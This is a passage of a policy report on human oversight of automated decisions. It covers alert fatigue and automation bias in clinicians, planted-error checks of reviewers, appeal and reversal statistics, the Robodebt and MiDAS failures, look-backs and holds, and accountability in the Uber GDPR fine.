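The most direct remedy for alert fatigue is to remove warnings that don't matter. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four useful alerts per admission, or one in twelve. The centre redesigned the system to produce 75% fewer alerts, and staff then accepted them more readily. If the redesign kept all the useful alerts, they would make up about one in three of those remaining.

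A hospital that changes its warning rules should check that useful warnings still appear. Staff can do this by running past cases in which a warning prevented harm through the new rules. A better override rate isn't enough evidence, because the rate would improve whether or not the new rules had also removed useful warnings.

More precise information about the patient can also help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers that appear only for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 37% of the 2,361 warnings, a low rate compared with those in Poly and colleagues' review. The rate ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, prescribers overrode 60% of the warnings, perhaps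 because the patient had already tolerated it. The hospital could test whether those patients need a different warning or no warning at all.

Adding explanations is less reliable. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the advice didn't remove the effect.

A warning about the advice itself may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One randomly chosen group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light showed the average rating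 from three AI models of different kinds. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light is a second automated check. It can help even if the physicians never become more sceptical in general, because it directs their attention to particular cases. But if all three models share the original model's mistake, the light stays green and may make a wrong answer more convincing. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so its results don't show which one helped. For a system that acts alone, the same ratings could be used to choose which cases to escalate.

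### Planted errors and limits on workload

An organisation can measure its staff's attention by planting errors and counting how many they catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. The software must remove the planted cases before they affect anyone.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 out of 20, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Pooling results for a team is therefore better than judging an individual on a handful of cases. Judging individuals would also give them a reason to hunt for the planted errors.

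The share of planted errors that checkers catch can correct the error estimate from a sample check. If checkers find six real errors in 1,000 decisions and catch 60% of planted errors, the best estimate is ten real errors, because they probably missed four. This holds only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. The organisation's own past mistakes, with names and dates changed, are a good source of realistic cases.

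Planted errors may also keep people alert, since a reviewer who comes across a mistake every day has a reason to keep looking. The medical trials can't show whether this works in ordinary jobs, because they used planted errors to measure attention during a single sitting, not to maintain it over months.

Time per case matters too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI model that graded students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or to find the model's weak areas and check those. The study didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so it is better evidence about motivation than about accuracy.

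A workload limit should start from how long a proper review takes. If it takes three minutes, someone with four hours a day for reviews can handle 80 cases, and any others should go to a colleague or wait. Nobody has established a safe number that applies everywhere. An organisation could find its own by comparing how many planted errors people catch in the first and last hours of a shift. If detection falls from 70% to 40%, for example, the shift is too long.

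### Knowledge, time, authority and means

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, from a collaboration between Duke and Erasmus MC, a Dutch hospital. They give four conditions under which a clinician's judgement can protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build in these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

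The Polish advisers had authority on paper, but little time or training. A hospital, job centre or laboratory could test each condition separately:

| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Plant errors of several types and see which types reviewers miss |
| Time | Time some careful reviews and compare them with the minutes available per case |
| Authority | Ask staff in confidence whether a manager has ever discouraged an override |
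| Means | Have staff carry out an override on a test case and confirm that the outcome changes |

The list doesn't include motivation. Faas and colleagues cite an account by Sterz and colleagues that includes both motivation, which it calls "fitting intentions", and self-control, which an exhausted reviewer may lack. The omission matters because the tax officials in Rhineland-Palatinate had the authority to examine random cases fully but often didn't.

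### Price's proposal for narrower roles

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that most clinicians can meet these conditions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that they lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that more teaching in medical schools won't remove automation bias. Where clinicians stay in the loop for now, he wants hospitals and regulators to give them clear, limited roles, training and support.

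For example, a hospital could ask a nurse to confirm that the software has the right patient and an up-to-date list of medicines, instead of asking whether its recommendation is sound. The nurse can check the list by talking to the patient, without knowing how the software works, and the hospital can measure whether the nurse does this well. But then nobody at the bedside is responsible for noticing when a recommendation based on correct data is wrong.

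Price's long-term answer is to make medical AI safe enough that staff in clinics with little medical expertise don't have to catch its mistakes. He wants developers and regulators to test it with minimal oversight by clinicians, as if for such a clinic, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. This goes further than most of the trials, which measure how doctors perform with AI. Price's test would reveal whether a system is safe only when an attentive specialist corrects it, before the system reaches a clinic without one.

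Central testing alone wouldn't be enough. Price describes software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Each hospital would need some checks of its own, and many small hospitals lack the staff. They might share a team of checkers, who would get more practice than one doctor checking a few results between patients.

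### Noticing faults when nobody reviews each case

As with the missing lead reminders, the ferritin laboratory's software stops doing something it should do, and no individual screen looks wrong. Wright and colleagues found the lead fault by counting reminders, and the laboratory could likewise count the low results its software finds. That count should be about ten a day with the correct limit, but it drops almost to zero with the mistyped one.

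Suppose the laboratory tells staff to check the limits whenever fewer than three low results appear in a day. If the count normally averages ten and varies only by chance, this rule will cause about one false alarm a year. The rule would catch the mistyped limit on the first day, whereas four random checks would have a 19% chance of doing so. A program can count the results and send the alarm, so the rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention to individual results.

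A count can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, because there is no earlier level to compare it with. It also works badly for a slow decline such as the one in the thyroid reminders. Test cases with known answers help with both, but staff have to create new ones regularly. Only a test patient entered after the amiodarone code changed would have exposed the thyroid fault, because one already on the drug would have kept the old code and still triggered the reminder.

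Where people do judge individual cases, the mammogram experiment is another reason to have them record their own answer before they see the software's. This takes longer, so it is easier to do for a sample than for every case.

It would be useful to test this with people whose job is to check automated decisions. In the two trials with altered ChatGPT advice, half of the recommendations given to the physicians who received errors were wrong. A low-stakes system might be wrong once in 100 cases or less often, so its checkers have much less reason to stay suspicious. They also do the job for months rather than 75 minutes.

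A trial could randomly assign checkers in laboratories or tax offices to see the software's answer either before or after giving their own, and plant one error in every 100 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 93 planted errors, and so 9,300 cases, in each group. If each group had 25 checkers who each examined 20 cases a day, this would take about four working weeks. The trial would need more cases if some checkers were much better than others. Continuing for six months would show whether any improvement lasts, and adding a third group that never saw the software's answer would show how many errors people miss on their own.

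## Whether correction after the fact repairs the harm

Even attentive checkers often find a fault only after it has affected people. Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and runs for 30 days before staff discover the fault. By then it has made 6,000 errors. If 5% of the people affected complain and half of them succeed, the deployer corrects 150 decisions, and the other 5,850 remain wrong.

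Doubling the share of people who complain would help another 150. Finding the fault after three days instead of 30 would prevent 5,400 errors. A deployer that can make only one improvement should therefore usually choose faster detection.

Real faults spread in the same way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of posts wrongly removed from Facebook and Instagram for "a very brief period", but doesn't give the number of days or posts. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a US government investigation of health insurers, describes a smaller case. Because of a programming error, one insurer's software failed to pass certain payment requests to a person. It used the wrong tax number for a physical therapy provider and denied a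 $108 payment. The insurer noticed only when the inspectors, who had picked the claim at random, asked for the file. It then told them the error might have affected 163 other requests.

The Global Privacy Assembly doubts that recourse means much once people have felt a decision's effects. Its value depends on how many wrong decisions the deployer eventually corrects and how much harm remains afterwards.

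### How many people appeal

Health insurers and social media platforms publish some of the largest sets of figures on appeals, which show that people rarely challenge a refusal. The figures also cover decisions that aren't low-stakes or automated, because staff make many of the insurers' decisions and some concern expensive treatment.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. These plans often require doctors to get the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance bought through HealthCare.gov, the federal website, and counts refusals to pay for care that patients have already received. Google's *Transparency Report* gives figures for videos YouTube removed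 in one quarter.

| Decision | Number | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Successful appeals as a share of all these decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage: refusal to approve care, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| HealthCare.gov: refusal to pay an in-network claim, 2024 | About 85 million | 0.3% | About a third | 0.1% |
| YouTube: removal of a video, one quarter | 9.1 million | 4.1% | 12.6% | 0.5% |

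The last column is approximate for YouTube because some appeals concern videos removed in an earlier quarter. The HealthCare.gov figure may understate how many people got their money, since a doctor can file a new claim instead of appealing, and the original claim still counts as denied.

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert after a refusal, and 51% were unsure.

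The EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to a large platform about its moderation decisions and then go to an independent dispute body. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them automatically. These figures exclude advertisements and items for sale.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent analysis of the platforms' reports, Maynard calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Only 14,989 disputes went to an outside body in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints.

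### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

When insurers reverse 80.7% of the refusals that people appeal, it is tempting to conclude that about 80% of all refusals are wrong. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b the share of correct decisions that they appeal. The share of appeals that concern a wrong decision is then

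ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

If 10% of decisions are wrong and people appeal 20% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones, 69% of appeals concern a wrong decision. If 1% of decisions are wrong and people still appeal 20% of the wrong ones but 0.1% of the correct ones, the figure is 67%. A perfect reviewer would reverse about two-thirds of appeals in both cases, although the first system makes ten times as many errors as the second.

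To estimate e, someone has to examine decisions that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this with a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts in medical billing checked each file against Medicare's rules, and physicians examined the cases that depended on medical need. The office estimated that 13% of the refusals to approve care were wrong because the requests met Medicare's rules. An earlier investigation by the office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed in 2014–2016. The two figures cover different years, and the older one includes refusals to pay, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

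Insurers reversed every wrong refusal of care in the sample that someone had appealed, but the appeals process did nothing for people who did not use it. Only 3% of all refusals of care were both wrong and reversed within three months, so more than three-quarters of the wrong ones still stood. Of the refusals to pay, 18% were wrong, and insurers had corrected about a third of those.

A successful appeal does not always mean the original decision was wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, both the insurer's refusal and its later approval were correct.

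The reversal rate also depends on who conducts the review. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% on HealthCare.gov. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines any refusal that the insurer upholds. KFF cites the inspectors' suggestion that this encourages insurers to look more carefully the first time. A low reversal rate may therefore mean that a deployer makes few mistakes or that it is reluctant to admit them.

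Platforms vary even more. In Maynard's figures, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users complained about, and YouTube reversed 9.6%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate", but it is a poor substitute for an actual error rate. YouTube suspended people about 1.5 million times for making clearly unfounded complaints. If it really receives that many unfounded complaints, they would lower its reversal rate without making its original decisions any more accurate.

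Meta estimates its error rate directly, by having staff relabel samples of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that around 91% of decisions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, so about 8–9% were wrong. If the Facebook rate also applied to its EU removals in early 2025, about two million of the 23.8 million were mistakes.

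Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content that people posted in one quarter. This figure looks much better than the other one because it includes all posts, most of which never come close to breaking a rule. The other figure is more useful to someone whose post has been removed. Neither figure is independent, because Meta's own labellers decide what counts as a mistake.

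### Appeals without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's independent dispute bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, but it could examine the disputed content in fewer than 3,000 cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. Among the subset of these cases where the platform had removed something, it disagreed in 52%.

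In the other 72% of its decisions, the centre found for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Maynard's analysis also found that platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided in late 2025, probably in large part because of defaults like these. Maynard suggests that stronger cases go further, or that platforms are too generous to themselves when reviewing their own decisions. Both may be true, but the defaults aren't evidence for either explanation.

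A default doesn't necessarily help the user, because the centre's decisions aren't binding and platforms don't consistently report whether they have followed them. People with suspended accounts fared worst. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of their cases but could examine the content in fewer than 150. Its decisions also took an average of 65 days, so a shop that sells through Instagram could lose two months of trade before the centre ruled in its favour.

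### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the welfare agency Centrelink corrected individual cases for years but kept the rule that caused the errors. The scheme began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

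Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in half a year of work, then spends the other half on benefits with no earnings, and reports all of this correctly. Averaged over the year, her earnings come to A$500 a fortnight. The software counts that amount as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculates a debt. To disprove it, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. Staff had previously done much of this checking. When the scheme went online in 2016, letters about such mismatches rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

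The government had plenty of warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way wasn't consistent with the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help for the public, but didn't settle whether the debts were legal. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor changed the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't find out about the rulings.

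Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Centrelink recalculated it as zero, and the case ended without a ruling on how the debt had been calculated. In November 2019 the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that her debt was invalid, but it had already taken her tax refund of about A$1,700. That month it also stopped relying on income averaging alone, more than four years after the scheme began.

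In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million, including legal costs, which comes to less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

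Refunds couldn't repair all the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported and looked for signs of fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarized how the claimants who sued said it worked. By their account, it spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, and so averaged people's earnings, as Robodebt also did.

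When the software found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many people had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked the online account where the questionnaire arrived. If they didn't reply within ten days, the software determined that they had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

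Claimants filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped letting the software make these findings alone later that year. Michigan's auditor general criticised the system and the agency's service to claimants in 2016. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% didn't involve fraud.

A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, unless the software sent people different cases, but the error rate was still higher than any agency should accept.

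By then the agency had refunded about US$21 million, but people who wanted compensation for their other losses waited much longer. The state argued that some had sued too late, but Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2019 that the time limit ran from when the state took their money. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court decided that they could claim damages. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

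A refund doesn't restore a person's credit record or return a home they have lost. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists ruined credit, worse health and preventable deaths among the harms of algorithms in public benefits. Its sources include a law review article by Rachael Kohl on Michigan's system.

Both governments ran these systems as routine administration. Comparing two sets of records is ordinary office work, and the average Robodebt demand was about A$4,000, so a single case could easily look like a minor correction. Both also relied on the person affected to object, although the agency had the data and the staff.

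A small check would have exposed the Michigan fault almost immediately. With 85% of findings wrong, a careful check of ten random findings would have had a more than 99% chance of catching at least five mistakes. For Robodebt, a checker would have needed payslips or bank records, because they couldn't tell from the tax data alone that the average was misleading.

### The look-back

A look-back doesn't depend on complaints, because the deployer finds the affected people itself. Laboratories have a well-developed rule for this. When a control sample gives a bad result, the laboratory evaluates every patient result since the last good control, which is the latest time the analyser was known to be working. PJLA's checklist for ISO 15189 includes this step.

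If the control passed at 8 a.m. and failed at 4 p.m., any result from those eight hours may be wrong. Running a control every two hours would cut that period to two hours. More frequent controls mean that a fault can affect fewer people and that finding them takes less work.

Control samples wouldn't reveal the mistyped ferritin limit, but staff could apply the same rule to the software. Every morning they could send a test result of 20 through the system, which should report it as low. If the software reported it as normal, the fault would have begun after the previous morning's test. The laboratory would then have to check about 200 results and correct only ten.

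The last good test is a safe starting point only if the fault would have made that test fail. A test with an adult's sample wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only children's samples. Once staff know the cause, they should look for the date it entered the system and go back that far.

PJLA's checklist also covers what happens after the search. If a comparison with other laboratories reveals a clinically significant problem, the laboratory reviews the patient results the problem could have affected, considers amending them, and advises the doctors who use them. Where appropriate, it also tells patients about incidents that harmed or could have harmed them. Without a duty like this, an organisation can fix its software without telling anyone or revisiting the earlier cases.

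Most deployers don't have such a rule, but they can prepare for a look-back by keeping the right information.

| What the deployer needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A log of every decision, with its date | Staff can't list the cases from the period of the fault |
| The inputs the system used | Staff know whom the fault may have affected, but can't work out the right answer |
| The version of the rules or model behind each decision | Staff have to recheck cases that the fault never touched |
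| Current contact details | A correction goes to an old address or an account that nobody opens |
| A duty to notify, with a named person and a deadline | The list of affected people stays in a file |

Brigham and Women's Hospital had no reliable log, so it had to use old backup tapes. Inputs matter too, as Appeals Centre Europe found when some platforms couldn't or wouldn't send it content.

With good records, a look-back can be quick. In the example at the start of this section, staff could run all 600,000 decisions from the 30 days through the corrected software and list those that come out differently. If this finds 95% of the 6,000 errors, and the deployer reaches and compensates 90% of those people, the look-back puts 5,130 decisions right instead of 150. Staff should check some of the changed decisions before sending anything out, because the corrected software may have its own faults.

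Rerunning a calculation can't correct a decision if the deployer never had the right inputs. Australia's government had annual incomes for most of the people it pursued for debts, but not what they had earned each fortnight. It decided to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, which probably let some people keep money they had been overpaid. That was better than asking several hundred thousand people for payslips a second time. A deployer can decide in advance to cancel a whole batch of decisions if it can't work out which ones were right.

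Keeping personal data for years carries risks too. A sensible minimum retention period is the longest time a fault could plausibly go unnoticed, plus the time needed to correct it. If the deployer thinks a fault could go unnoticed for a year, it shouldn't delete the inputs after 30 days.

### Making decisions wait

A deployer can also delay when a decision takes effect. Meta's entry on disinfocode.eu, for example, describes an automatic 24-hour hold before an advertisement runs, while software and staff check it for violations.

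A hold fully protects people only if someone finds the fault before the hold ends. In the example with 200 errors a day, if staff take 30 days to find the fault, a two-day hold lets them cancel the last 400 errors, but the other 5,600 still do harm. If a daily test finds the fault within a day, the deployer can cancel every wrong decision before it takes effect. Without a test, a sample check or some other active search, a hold mostly makes everyone wait longer.

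A hold also delays people whose decisions are correct. At 20,000 decisions a day, a two-day hold keeps 40,000 waiting at any time. The delay is tolerable for a ferritin result, since the patient has already been tired for months, but it could be fatal for a potassium result, because a very high level can stop the heart. A bank can't wait two days to block a stolen card either.

Holds suit non-urgent decisions that take something away from people. A welfare agency could send its calculation at once but wait 60 days before collecting, and pay anything it owes the person immediately. During that time it could fully check a random sample of the debts and suspend collection if it found too many errors. The person would also have time to object, but the agency shouldn't treat silence as agreement. In Michigan, people who never saw the questionnaire had no real chance to respond within their ten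 days.

A hold and a look-back work well together because the hold limits how many wrong decisions take effect and the look-back finds those that got through. When a system has to act within seconds, only the look-back is available, so its records matter even more.

### When later correction is enough

Later correction is enough when the deployer can find nearly everyone affected and restore what they lost before the harm grows. A toll company usually meets this test if it refunds a wrong €20 penalty within a week, along with any bank charge the penalty caused. A refund after six months may not be enough if the driver has borrowed money to pay the penalty or a debt collector has become involved.

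Even a fairly quick reversal can come too late. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a cancer patient whose insurer refused a CT scan that doctors needed to see how far the disease had spread. The insurer reversed its refusal after five weeks. This counts as a successful appeal in the statistics, although it did not undo the delay.

A deployer that relies on later correction should be able to show how many of its mistakes it has corrected. Like the inspectors, it could examine a random sample of decisions at least three months old, including those that nobody complained about. For each wrong decision, staff would record whether the organisation had already corrected it, how long that took and what the person had lost in the meantime. The number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, finding about 100 errors takes a sample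 of 10,000. If 75 of those 100 remain uncorrected, the deployer can't rely on its complaints process to correct most of its mistakes.

The deployer should also measure the time from the first wrong decision to the day someone notices the fault. Many organisations record only the time from the first complaint, which would miss most of Robodebt's history. A short follow-up call to people who did get a correction could reveal costs that the refund didn't cover, such as overdraft fees or a missed rent payment.

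The look-back is easy to rehearse. A manager could pick a day from last spring, invent a fault in one rule, and ask staff for a list of everyone it would have affected, with the correct decision and a working address for each. If staff produce the list by the afternoon, the organisation can probably correct a real fault of that kind. If they find that someone deleted the inputs in June, the organisation has discovered the gap in its records without harming anyone.

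## Who answers for a decision no person made

Someone has to carry out look-backs, suspensions and sample checks, but with automated decisions it is often unclear who. Suppose an online shop buys software that decides 2,400 refund requests a day. The software pays nine in ten immediately and refuses the rest, mostly because the courier's records show no returned parcel. It refuses a refund to a customer who sent back a €30 pair of shoes and has a post office receipt. The customer service agent who reads her complaint didn't make the decision, and neither the refunds manager nor the software's supplier knew about it.

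The shop has three duties here. Someone has to answer for the outcome by telling her why the software refused and accepting that the refusal was the shop's own decision. Someone has to correct it by paying her and any other customers with the same problem. Someone also has to find out why the software missed her parcel and fix the cause so that it doesn't happen again.

People can easily perform one duty and consider the matter closed. The agent can apologise and send €30 in five minutes, but if they can't report the missing parcel record, the software will refuse more customers tomorrow. Similarly, Australia's Centrelink recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero but kept the method that had produced the original debt.

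Each duty also requires different powers. An agent who can issue payments can correct a refusal, but only someone who can change the software or its data can prevent the next one. One test is whether the named person could do the job today without asking permission.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

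Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes a similar problem with self-driving cars that rely on a human driver to take over in an emergency. Wagner cites studies which found that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds and almost a kilometre in 35. Wagner argues that the driver is there to reassure the public and to ensure that a specific person is liable after an accident.

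The refund shop could put an employee in the same position by naming the agent on duty as the "approver" of every decision. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the agent would have 12 seconds for each of the 2,400 requests. Wagner quotes the same figure for the average time an EU border guard has to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Twelve seconds is too short to check a post office receipt properly, but the agent would still be recorded as the approver of every wrong refusal.

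In a low-stakes system, the agent is more likely to get a poor appraisal than to be taken to court. The greater harm is that people stop looking for the cause once they decide the agent was careless. For example, the shop might send the agent on a training course while the software continues to miss parcels.

### A signature that changes nothing

Naming an approver could also help an organisation avoid the rules on automated decisions. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is fully automated except for a person who rubber-stamps its output. Rules for automated decisions may not apply because a person formally decided, while rules for human decisions assume the person used some judgement. Wagner criticises most regulation for treating a decision as either human or automated when the result depends on both.

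Another of Wagner's examples is software that uses booking records and social media data to estimate how likely air passengers are to be criminals. Police officers then choose whom to search. They are free to ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to, partly because police forces use the searches to calibrate it. Wagner bases this on conversations with people who know the subject, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often officers ignored the software.

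European law is harder to avoid in this way than Wagner suggests. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies after a "token review".

How long a reviewer spent on each case and how often they changed the outcome can help show whether a review was a token one. An agent who confirms 2,400 decisions at 12-second intervals and changes none of them is almost certainly not reviewing them. In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority similarly argued that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

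### The Dutch fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 over decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The events took place between 2018 and 2022.

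Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. If it flagged possible fraud, such as a needless detour to increase the fare, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the case, explains that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They significantly affected drivers, who couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

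Uber disputes some of this, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

Uber's fine is for making fully automated decisions and for giving drivers too little information about them. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives one sum for both breaches, so it doesn't show how much of the fine is for the missing human involvement. According to the summary, dated 8 October 2026, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and there is no final court decision yet.

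The appeal could matter a great deal. Courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR, according to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land. It is also unclear whether Uber relied on one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the one for decisions necessary for a contract. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, notes that the authority's announcement doesn't address this.

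The fine makes the company answer for its decisions, whichever engineer or manager set the rules. Part of the problem was that Uber hadn't answered to the drivers. A spokesman for the authority told Newman (2026), in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, that drivers had too little information about the reasons for a deactivation to understand or challenge it. But the fine doesn't correct anything for the drivers. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action to seek compensation, Sterling reports. The fine came six years after the drivers' complaint reached the French regulator in 2020.

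A driver suspended for a day or two loses income immediately, though the suspension could easily look low-stakes to a company that knows it can reverse it. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, quote the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." An appeal process wouldn't meet that standard because, as Kaamel explains, a later appeal is a remedy and doesn't change the fact that software made the original decision.

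The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must in principle answer a request for review within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### Builder and deployer

The Uber case involved no outside supplier, so the authority didn't have to divide responsibility between the company that built the software and the company that used it. Responsibility is harder to assign in the refund shop's case because the shop bought its software.

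The shop should answer to its customers for every refusal. It chose the software, and its customers have no contract with the supplier. Only the shop can correct a refusal, because it has the customer's money and contact details. The cause determines who can prevent the next one. If the shop set the return period to 14 days instead of 30, it has to change the setting, but if the supplier's code misreads courier records, the supplier has to fix the code.

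Suppliers can have legal duties of their own. Rijo notes that the *SCHUFA* judgment brought credit agencies under Article 22. The same reasoning could apply to a supplier's fraud scores, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

Default settings are a likely source of disputes. Suppose the software arrives set to refuse anyone with a fraud score above 70, and the shop never changes this. If the setting proves too strict, the supplier can say the shop was free to change it, and the shop can say it trusted the supplier's expertise. To avoid this, a named manager at the shop should approve each default before launch, as if the manager had chosen it.

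After the Uber fine, the lawyers Schumann and Derkacz advised businesses to audit their supplier arrangements and contractual protections. A promise to reimburse losses is of limited use to the shop, because few €30 refunds are worth a legal claim. The shop would gain more from a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates, keep old versions available, hand over the records needed to review past decisions, and tell the shop about any faults that other clients report.

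Suppose 40 shops use the software and each has a 10% chance per day of noticing a fault. A shop on its own would take ten days on average to notice it. There is a 98.5% chance that at least one of the 40 will notice it on the first day, and if every shop reports faults to the supplier, the supplier can then warn the others.

### The EDPS's checklist as a way to assign the work

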